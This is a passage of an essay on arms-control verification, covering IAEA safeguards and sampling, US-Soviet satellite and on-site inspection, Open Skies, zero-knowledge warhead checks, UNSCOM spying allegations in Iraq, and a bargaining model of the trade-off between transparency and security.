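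Seals and cameras partly make up for this weakness. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors do not have to measure its contents again. A camera in a storage hall records whether anyone has moved the containers. It may also film workers, but the inspectors are interested in the containers.

### Limits on the inspectors

INFCIRC/153 sets careful limits on inspectors as well as on the states they inspect. Inspectors work for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody has diverted material to weapons. On routine visits they have "access only to the strategic points" that the IAEA and the government have agreed on in advance, plus the accounting records. The IAEA must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", may require only the minimum information it needs, and may not pass what it learns to other governments. If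 a design is especially sensitive, inspectors may have to study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there.

There is even a limit on inspectors' time. For each reactor it is a sixth of a working year, or 50 days for one inspector. For a plant producing 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year at 4 per cent enrichment, the formula gives a maximum of about 116 inspector-days. The 1946 estimate was 300 inspectors, though for a plant whose product could have gone straight into bombs.

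The inspected state can also object to individual inspectors, send its own officials to accompany them, and take most disputes to arbitration. But it can't use arbitration to challenge a finding by the IAEA's governing board that the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has occurred. This seems a sensible balance, because it lets the state contest how inspectors treat it without letting it postpone the board's verdict by appealing.

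Judged by the six questions, these safeguards are among the clearest cases of verification. Inspectors watch declared material for one purpose, learn little about anyone's private life, and use tools that would be hard to repurpose.

### How few containers inspectors need to open

Inspectors also limit the intrusion by sampling. Suppose a store holds N containers, a cheat must falsify d of them to get enough material, and inspectors open n at random. Each falsified container has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d, so the chance of catching the cheat is about:

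1 − (1 − n/N)^d

If 50 of 1,000 containers are false, inspectors who check about 58 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the cheat needs to falsify only one container, they have to open 950 for the same chance.

| False containers among 1,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50 | 59 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 1 | 950 |

The first row shows 59 because the formula gives 58.2 and the IAEA always rounds up. The IAEA's glossary gives the same formula, rearranged to find n. The formula is an approximation, since inspectors do not open the same container twice. An exact calculation for the first row gives 57. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that the exact method saves at most three checks in every case relevant to safeguards.

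The amount of material needed for a bomb determines d, the number of items a cheat would have to empty. In an example from the IAEA's statistical manual of 1982, a fuel factory has 12,000 items in its feed store, each containing 20 kg of low-enriched uranium, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. A cheat who empties items completely has to empty 75. Inspectors who open 470 items, fewer than 4 per cent of the total, then have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty item.

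The manual shows that taking a little from several stores doesn't improve a cheat's chances if inspectors plan each sample as though the whole amount might come from that store. Somebody who takes a third of the material from each of three stores has about a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection at each one. The chance of escaping at all three is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5 per cent, the same as for taking everything from one store.

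Sampling is therefore enough when a violation has to involve many of the items that inspectors can check. It can fail even in a nuclear store if each can holds 8 kg of plutonium, because one can is then a significant quantity, d is 1, and inspectors have to verify or seal nearly all the cans. If a single person could cause a catastrophe, as in the scenario behind Nick Bostrom's proposal, the same arithmetic points towards watching almost everybody.

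The calculation also depends on two assumptions. The first is that an inspector who opens a false container will recognise it. Measurement errors can hide the removal of a small amount from each container, so the IAEA also measures some items more precisely. The second is that N includes everything, an assumption that failed badly in Iraq.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council uncovered a large undeclared enrichment programme. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for its wartime bomb and later abandoned. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspectors did not visit. Larger samples would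 not have exposed the programme, because the routine inspectors were sampling from Iraq's own list.

The IAEA already had a formal remedy. INFCIRC/153 allows "special inspections" beyond the agreed points if a state's information is inadequate, though the IAEA must consult the state first and the state can dispute the need. When the IAEA tried to use this power at two undeclared sites in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Special inspections are poorly suited to routine searches because they imply an accusation.

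That year the IAEA began a review of how to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. According to the IAEA's glossary, the agency could take some of the resulting measures under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority. Those others led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that each state decides whether to accept.

A state that accepts the Additional Protocol declares much more, including factories that make parts for enrichment machines, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and a description of every building on a nuclear site. It also declares its uranium mines. INFCIRC/153 had exempted mining from safeguards, the opposite of what the 1946 plan intended. The protocol still allows a country to own a mine, but hiding one is itself a breach.

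Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They may also visit other places to resolve a question about the declarations. But the protocol forbids the IAEA from mechanically or systematically verifying all the extra information, and it provides for managed access to protect commercial secrets.

Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which they had begun to do at declared sites before the protocol existed. One member of a two-person team wipes surfaces with cotton cloths while the other handles the rest of the kit, to avoid contaminating the sample. A laboratory then looks for specks of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measures the isotopes in each one. According to the IAEA's glossary, analysing single particles can reveal several different activities, whereas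 analysing the whole cloth gives only an average. A plant that has declared only low-enriched uranium should not contain particles of bomb-grade material, but finding them doesn't prove cheating, because second-hand equipment can carry particles from another country.

This technique suits structured transparency unusually well, because a cloth can reveal undeclared enrichment without anyone reading an engineer's emails. But the IAEA now also evaluates each country as a whole, using satellite images, trade records, scientific papers, news reports and information from other governments. An analyst who reads scientists' papers comes a little closer to the consultants' inspectors, who would have checked where scientists worked. According to the glossary, the analysis maps technically plausible routes to a bomb and does not judge a state's intentions. Russia and several other governments nevertheless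 complained in the early 2010s that the approach could become subjective and give too much weight to rivals' intelligence.

### Why some states still refuse

The IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025, out of 191 with some form of safeguards agreement. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* found that at the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. For 31 such states, the IAEA could conclude for 2024 only that their declared material remained in peaceful use, roughly what it could have concluded about Iraq in 1990. Another 61 states had a protocol, but the IAEA was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities.

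Many of the states without a protocol have little or no nuclear material and may see the extra paperwork as pointless. Others have refused for political reasons. Egypt has long objected to taking on new obligations while Israel, which most governments believe to have nuclear weapons, stays outside the treaty. Iran applied the protocol for some years and then stopped, and its current dispute with the IAEA is partly about inspectors' access.

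Brazil has raised two further objections, the first of which concerns industrial secrets. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges (spinning enrichment machines) at its Resende plant, and the IAEA eventually agreed to check the uranium going in and out without a full view of the centrifuges. That dispute arose under the ordinary agreement, but it suggests that managed access can meet this kind of concern. The second objection is harder to answer. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. The protocol would let the IAEA look further into Brazil's civilian industry, but neither the protocol nor the ordinary agreement entitles the agency to count American or Russian warheads.

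## The United States and the Soviet Union: how spying became lawful checking

The American and Soviet governments checked each other, and no international body has ever counted their warheads. Much of the observation they eventually agreed to was of a kind the Soviet Union had at first called espionage.

### Eisenhower's offer

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange full plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph the sites from the air. He presented the proposal, which became known as Open Skies, as a protection against surprise attack, since neither side could mass its forces unseen. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told him the same day that it was a plan for espionage.

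Khrushchev had reason to object. The offer was equal on paper, but a Soviet diplomat could already buy American maps and read American defence budgets, while the positions of Soviet bases and the weakness of the Soviet bomber force were secret. The offer also set no limit on weapons, so although the flights would have been mutual and agreed, there was no rule to check the photographs against.

American U-2 spy planes photographed the Soviet Union from July 1956 until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. That August, an American satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. In 1962, Soviet diplomats asked the United Nations to condemn spying from space. They dropped the demand the following year, by which time the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites.

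### Three inspections or seven

Satellites were little help in detecting underground nuclear tests. In early 1963, Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and Washington was asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had hinted that about three inspections would be enough, but the Americans denied this.

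Daley describes each number as a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, given that inspections offered chances to spy as well as reassurance. Neither came from a technical calculation, but the difference between them mattered. If there were 100 ambiguous tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have about a 26 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven visits about 52 per cent, by the sampling formula used for nuclear stores. The chances would be better with either number if seismologists could pick out the tremors most likely to be tests.

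The negotiators never agreed on inspections. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Both countries moved their testing underground and carried out more than a thousand more tests.

The same gap in the evidence recently led to another dispute. A comprehensive test ban has been open for signature since 1996 but has never entered into force. In February 2026, American officials accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the shock to disguise it (Rusten, 2026, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*). China denied it. The treaty organisation's sensors had recorded two tremors 12 seconds apart that day, both far below the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of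 TNT at which the network can identify a test. The organisation's head said that no one could determine the cause from this data alone. Inspectors on the ground might be able to, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

### What the two sides promised in 1972

The 1972 agreements did not rely on inspectors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Silos and missile submarines are large enough to count from orbit, which is one reason negotiators limited launchers rather than warheads. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, credits better satellites and sensors with allowing the United States to discuss limits in the late 1960s that would have been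 unthinkable a decade earlier.

Both agreements contained the same three promises. Each side would use its national technical means in line with international law, would not interfere with the other side's, and would not deliberately hide things from them. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, repeated these promises almost unchanged. Its text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), exempts two things from the ban on concealment: ordinary covering practices at missile bases and shelters that protect weapons from the weather.

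Before 1972 the Soviet Union could have hidden a new silo under a false roof without breaking any promise to the United States. After that, building the roof would itself have been a breach, much as opening an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. The two governments also set up a private commission where each could raise complaints. The Soviet Union complained there about the large shelters that American crews put over silos during construction, and in 1977 the United States made the shelters smaller.

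After the two governments consented to being watched, the satellites still photographed everything they passed over. Neither government had to tell the other what it had seen or limit what it did with the pictures. The same cameras were now used both to verify the agreements and to gather general military intelligence. The agreements never used the word "satellite", and the United States did not publicly admit to having photographic ones until 1978. The promises did not legalise human spies or another U-2 flight.

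The arrangement caught a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one of that type. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, but admitted it in 1989.

Missile tests were harder to check. A missile on a test flight radios back measurements of its performance, called telemetry, and each side listened to the other's. SALT II, signed in 1979, let both sides encrypt these signals except where encryption impeded verification. When the Soviet Union encrypted much of its telemetry, the United States could not easily explain which signals it needed without revealing which ones it could read.

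These promises appear mainly in treaties between two powers. In the Alva Myrdal Centre's data on 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that all ten clauses against interference and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. The pattern probably has exceptions, since the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which had 22 original parties, also forbids both. The tendency still makes sense, because a country without satellites gains little from promising to stay visible to governments it cannot watch in return.

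### Living at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 added other checks to satellite surveillance because satellites could not reliably distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one. The treaty banned the medium-range SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25, and their first stages looked much alike. The factory at Votkinsk assembled SS-25s and shipped them in closed canisters, which could also have hidden SS-20s.

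By then the Americans had become nervous about inspection themselves. For months they had demanded the right to inspect any suspect site at any time. They backed away from this demand in the summer of 1987, after the Soviets had shown that they might agree and American officials had considered what Soviet inspectors could see in the United States. Vaynman reports in *Enemies in Agreement* that verification still topped the list of unsettled issues when Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel that September. The following year, discussing another possible treaty, Secretary of State George Shultz described this transparency-security trade-off when he spoke of weighing "the intrusiveness of inspections we require" against the effect on America's own security.

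As a compromise, each country let the other watch one gate. Up to thirty Americans lived at Votkinsk, and up to thirty Soviet inspectors lived near the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Both groups could patrol outside the perimeter but could not enter the factories. At the gate they could weigh and measure vehicles, but could look inside only those big enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk the Americans could have a missile canister opened only eight times a year. For the other canisters they relied on an X-ray scanner called CargoScan, which measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed.

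The scanner caused the most serious dispute. Soviet officials worried that its images might disclose more about the SS-25 than the treaty required, and they wanted detailed operating rules before inspectors used it. In March 1990 the factory sent out several missiles without letting the inspectors scan them, despite their protests. The United States treated this as a violation. The two sides soon agreed on procedures, and scanning went ahead.

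The inspectors at the gates worked under limits that did not apply to satellites. They stayed outside the buildings where they might have learned most, and the rules set which part of a missile they could X-ray. They did not check warheads. The treaty let each side remove the warheads before destroying a missile, and neither side had to show what happened to them.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements out of 100. The INF Treaty came third with 54, behind New START (57) and START I (59), the 1991 treaty that cut long-range forces. The exact scores depend on the weights Wan and colleagues chose, which are highest for the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. By their explanation, American and Soviet negotiators could demand rigorous checks because each side had an equal incentive and ability to insist on them.

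These systems also have a good record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START, though successful cheating would not be known. National intelligence deserves some of the credit, along with the inspectors. The most important INF dispute concerned a Russian cruise missile that the United States said violated the treaty, and the American case rested on national intelligence gathered after INF inspections ended in 2001. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

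### Open Skies again, with rules

In 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea, and in 1992 NATO members and former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002. Each country had to accept flights up to a yearly quota, and could not make more than that number itself. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus jointly, and only two for Portugal.

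The treaty also limited how much detail the aircraft's sensors could record. Photographs could show detail down to 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry, while the limits were 50 centimetres for infrared and 3 metres for radar. The host had 72 hours' notice, inspected the aircraft, saw the route in advance and put its own officials on board. It could close off territory only for air safety, not for national security. The host received a copy of the images, and any other member could buy one. A small country without satellites could therefore look at the same images as the United States and argue about them openly.

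The rules covered far more than the 1955 proposal had, but the flights were still meant to build confidence rather than to detect a particular violation. Members could also use the pictures to check other agreements. Wan and colleagues gave Open Skies a score of 36, above the average even for treaties on high-risk weapons, because host countries had to admit the flights automatically and over wide areas.

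American critics accused Russia of benefiting from flights over other countries while restricting flights over its own territory. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, kept aircraft away from its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in 2019 refused part of a flight over a military exercise. In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia also appeared to be using the images to plan strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe. The treaty allowed the images to be used only for its own purposes, but nobody could check how a country's military used its copies.

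Supporters answered that commercial satellites sold pictures about as sharp, and that Russia had military satellites as well. Their answer greatly weakens the accusation about targeting, though an aircraft can fly under cloud and arrive when no satellite is due. The complaints about Kaliningrad and the exercise were stronger, because they concerned access that the treaty plainly promised. Many European members shared those complaints but wanted to stay in the treaty and argue.

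The United States left the treaty in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images of Russia to the United States. It did not get assurances it considered adequate, and it left in December 2021. The treaty continues among the other members, although Eisenhower had devised the idea for the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

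New START brought inspectors closer to the warheads. START I had counted every missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* notes that New START had both sides report the actual number on each missile, and attributes their willingness to decades of practice with inspections. At a missile base, according to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors could count the deployed missiles and check how many warheads one of them carried. The host covered the warheads first, so inspectors counted the covered shapes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?*, the two sides carried out eighteen visits a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, under rules detailed enough to specify that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape".

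Counting objects by their shape is not enough to verify a treaty under which countries dismantle warheads, because a country could hand over a dummy and keep the real weapon. Measuring a warhead's radiation could prove that it is genuine, but a full measurement would also reveal its materials and design.

The usual way to check a warhead without revealing secret measurements is to use an information barrier. A detector takes the reading, a sealed computer compares it with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The computer may check for simple properties, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium, or for a close match with a reference warhead. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002. Both sides find it difficult to trust the computer, because the host fears that it will store the secret reading and the inspector fears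 a hidden switch that always turns on the green light. One remedy is to build two identical machines and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the physicists Glaser and Goldston and the computer scientist Barak proposed a method in which the detectors never record the secret. They explained it with marbles. Suppose a host wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing that number, which is 30. The host brings two closed buckets, each holding 70 marbles. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each. Finding 100 in both shows that the cups matched, but the inspector doesn't learn that they held 30 because the host never disclosed the 70.

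A host whose second cup held only 20 could prepare buckets of 70 and 80, but the inspector might swap the pairing and find 90 and 110. The host has a one-in-two chance of going undetected in each round. After five rounds with fresh buckets, the chance of going undetected every time falls to 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

In the real procedure, the cups are a reference warhead and the warhead under test, and the buckets are detectors. A machine fires neutrons through each warhead, and the detectors on the far side count how many get through. The host secretly preloads each detector with counts. If 1,200 neutrons should reach one detector and the agreed total is 5,000, the host preloads about 3,800. With a genuine warhead, every detector ends up at about 5,000, and the picture is blank. If somebody has removed material and 1,500 neutrons get through instead, that detector reads about 5,300.

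Random variation could still reveal the secret. Neutron counts scatter by roughly the square root of their average, or about 35 for a count of 1,200. If the preload were exactly 3,800 every time, the inspector could infer the 1,200 from that scatter. The host therefore makes the preload vary randomly in the same way. The total then scatters by √5,000, or about 71, however it divides between preload and neutrons. The inspector would still notice an excess of 300, which is more than four times that scatter.

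Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the method by computer simulation. In 2016 a group including Glaser and Goldston demonstrated it on blocks of aluminium and steel, a simpler task than checking a warhead in a military store. The method proves only that two objects match, so the reference warhead has to be genuine. Inspectors could pick one at random from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its deterrent with dummies. A failed test can reveal something about a warhead's design, even if the warhead was only badly aligned. No treaty has used the technique, but it comes closer than almost any other proposal to showing whether a warhead is genuine without revealing anything else.

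### What remains after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but its verification had broken down well before that. On-site inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, and both sides stopped exchanging data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that in 2024 American officials could still judge, from national technical means alone, that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit on deployed warheads by a small amount. Their wording reflects how much less certain such estimates are than an inspector's count at the base.

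Both countries keep their satellites and other sensors, and the test-ban network still monitors for explosions. They also still warn each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025). New START's promise not to interfere with national technical means no longer applies. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests has a similar clause, but it protects only the means used to check that treaty. CFR warns that if an early-warning satellite stopped working now, analysts might suspect that an attack was starting.

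Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Moscow would keep to the expired limits as long as Washington did (TRT World, *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*). An American official told reporters that month that he knew of no informal agreement to do so (RFE/RL, *New START*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

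Morić and Korda propose returning to something like the 1972 bargain, with better satellites and more active help from the country being watched. Each country would open its silo doors, or uncover the warheads on a missile, as the other's satellite passed overhead. This would avoid on-site inspections, which Russia currently opposes. The satellites could not distinguish real warheads from decoys, but a country that displayed three objects on a missile would show that the missile did not carry ten warheads. The countries would need to make a new promise not to interfere with each other's satellites.

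## Iraq and Iran: inspectors accused of spying

Iraq had much less choice about inspections than the American and Soviet governments, which negotiated how each would check the other and could each refuse. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the United Nations Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and sent inspectors to make sure it happened.

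### Anytime, anywhere

UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It created the Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held. UNSCOM could inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, and the Council kept its ban on Iraqi oil exports in place until the work was finished.

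Iraq hid a great deal from the start, so in August 1991 the UN Security Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or vehicle. This was the "anytime, anywhere" inspection that American officials had dropped from the INF talks, but Iraq had no right to inspect anyone in return.

In practice, the inspectors' access was narrower. In 1996 UNSCOM agreed to send only a few inspectors at first into sites Iraq called sensitive. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors into eight presidential compounds.

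UNSCOM also depended on other governments, which lent it most of its experts. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Inspectors need intelligence to find weapons that a police state is hiding. The United States had the most to offer, but it was also trying to overthrow Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein.

### What came out in 1999

Iraq stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October. UNSCOM's staff left Baghdad in December, just before American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe*, citing sources in Annan's office, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on Saddam's security services, and that this information had helped it choose targets for the December bombing.

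The Clinton administration confirmed part of this, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. At UNSCOM's request, it had supplied aerial photographs and installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It pointed out that UN resolutions explicitly called on governments to help with intelligence. The *Post* then reported that UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy had received only the intercepts relevant to disarmament. The United States had kept the rest, which officials said it had obtained while helping UNSCOM.

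In February, Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who had led UNSCOM inspections before resigning the previous August, alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. Close cooperation would not prove misuse, since UNSCOM relied on governments for help. It was unclear how much UNSCOM had known about the American role.

The most damaging report came on 2 March. The *Post*, citing "knowledgeable U.S. officials", reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM equipment they installed, to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. From 1996, this equipment sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi factories to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer explains in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike the operation Washington had confirmed, this one was unknown to UNSCOM and had nothing to do with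 banned weapons. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, denied knowing of such an operation.

The evidence is therefore stronger for the radio intercepts than for the hidden antennas. The government admitted the intercepts, but the account of the antennas comes from anonymous officials, and nobody in authority publicly confirmed or denied it. If the March report was right, American technicians had repurposed a monitoring system without the knowledge of the organisation that ran it.

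### The same guards for the weapons and the president

American officials defended the radio intercepts by blaming Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its illicit weapons and the regime. They were right that the same institutions did both. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how one body, the Special Security Office, was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam safe, so anyone listening for orders to move a missile would also hear about his bodyguards.

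This is the bundling problem, in which collecting one fact brings in others. It explains why the United States collected the extra material, but doesn't justify keeping it. UNSCOM could have sorted the recordings itself and destroyed whatever was unrelated to weapons, although it would have needed linguists and codebreakers it did not have. This defence does not apply to the March allegation, which concerned ordinary military communications.

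### What replaced UNSCOM

The Security Council was already divided. The United States and Britain wanted Iraq fully disarmed before sanctions ended, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring. A review panel reported in March 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated", but that important gaps remained, especially on biological weapons. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was not a neutral judge of inspection. The panel recommended monitoring that would be, "if anything, more intrusive", but wanted the inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible and to work only on what the Council's resolutions required.

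In December 1999 the Council abolished UNSCOM and created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Its inspectors were UN staff, and no government paid them. Blix accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that UNMOVIC should give them no information in return. The reform changed who held the data but left the inspectors' right of access as broad as before.

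Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when American troops were gathering nearby. Over the next four months, UNMOVIC inspectors made more than 700 visits, including some to presidential palaces. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but found no sign that Iraq had restarted its chemical or biological programmes. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though Saddam had planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

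### When no level of access works

Iraq had little left to hide, yet it obstructed the inspectors who could have established this. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman offer an explanation based on a bargaining model with two states. The first might secretly build weapons, and the second might respond with an attack, sanctions or weapons of its own. A deal would save both states money and reduce the risk they face, but the first state has to decide whether to admit inspectors.

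The model runs in short periods and depends on a few quantities:

- **λ** is the chance that one period of secret work produces the new weapon, and **k** is the cost of that work.
- **τ** is the chance that the other state detects the work in that period. It is lower if the arming state stays closed, so that only spies and satellites watch it, and higher if it opens up to inspectors.
- **W** is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, and **V** is what it gets if the other state catches and punishes it.
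- **S** is the surplus, meaning everything that a deal saves the two states together.
- **δ**, a number slightly below 1, measures how much the next period matters compared with this one.

A "closed deal", with no inspectors, is possible only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of working on it. The left side is the expected penalty. In the model, cheating is discovered either when the weapon succeeds, which everyone is assumed to learn, or when the other state notices the work first. The cheating state then loses its share of the surplus, which is at most S.

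In an example with invented numbers, lasting peace is worth 100 to the two states together. If they fought today, the arming state could expect 30 and the other state 65, so fighting would destroy a surplus of 5. With the weapon, the arming state could expect 60. Let λ be 5 per cent, k be 0.1 and δ be 0.99. The temptation is then 0.99 × 0.05 × 30 − 0.1, or about 1.4. If satellites have a 10 per cent chance of detecting the work in each period, the expected penalty is about 0.7, which is less than the temptation, so the arming state will cheat. A closed deal can hold only if the chance of detection is at least about 24 per cent.

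Inspectors can raise that chance, but they may also learn things that would help their state fight the host. An "open deal" therefore has to meet a second condition, which is that each state must be at least as well off keeping the deal as breaking it. The inspecting state could break it by attacking once its inspectors had seen enough, and the host could break it by throwing the inspectors out and starting to arm. The more useful the inspectors' knowledge is in a war, the harder this condition is to meet. With the same numbers, the deal fails once access raises the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict from 65 to more than about 68.6.

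In the table, the host loses whatever the inspecting state gains from access.

| Access | Chance of detection per period | Inspecting state's prospects in a conflict | Does it deter cheating? | Is it safe for the host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 65 | No | Yes |
| Declared factories | 20% | 67 | No | Yes |
| Palaces and security offices as well | 40% | 72 | Yes | No |

No row has "yes" in both columns. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum chance of detection the transparency requirement and the maximum safe openness the security requirement. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of access works, even if both governments honestly want a deal. The deal would hold if inspectors could detect cheating 40 per cent of the time while raising the other state's prospects to only 66 per cent. The INF Treaty's single gate and limited scanner achieved something like this.

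In the model, if openness gave the inspecting state no military advantage, some level of access would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Distrust alone therefore doesn't prevent arms control, because inspections can remove the need for trust. The model also complicates the usual advice that a total ban is easier to check than a ceiling. One hidden bomb matters much less if a country is allowed a hundred, so a ceiling can work with weaker monitoring.

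A host may also want to hide weakness from inspectors. Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have needed. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", acceptable only while other countries did not know. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which required no inspectors because nobody could build a battleship unnoticed.

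### How well the model explains Iraq

Iraq fits the model closely. It had possessed chemical and biological weapons and had come close to building a nuclear one, and its scientists still knew how to make them. American intelligence had missed much of this before 1991, and investigators uncovered further concealed work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Satellites and spies alone would therefore not have been enough to monitor Iraq's weapons programs.

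Full access would have been dangerous for Saddam personally. The United States was supporting coup plots against him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with the plotters. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also slept in them. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the Special Security Office or similar sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

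Coe and Vaynman take most of this from a single 2018 study by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. Koblentz found no evidence for the older explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons, and plenty against it. The pattern of obstruction supports him, since a bluff aimed at Iran would not need to centre on the president's bodyguards. But in the early 1990s Iraq was also obstructing inspectors to hide a biological weapons programme, so fear for the regime can't explain everything.

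Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. This is much less certain. A deal needs a reward for compliance, and the United States was reluctant to offer one. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. Iraq opened its palaces to inspectors in the winter of 2002, but the United States still invaded. Four months under threat of attack may not be a fair test of permanent inspection, but the episode suggests the United States wanted more from Iraq than proof of disarmament.

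### Iran and the resolution of June 2025

A neutral third party could avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and revealing only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that this fails if a government doubts the monitor's impartiality or fears that an enemy has penetrated it, as the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM. Iran now says that the IAEA is biased and that Iran's enemies have penetrated it.

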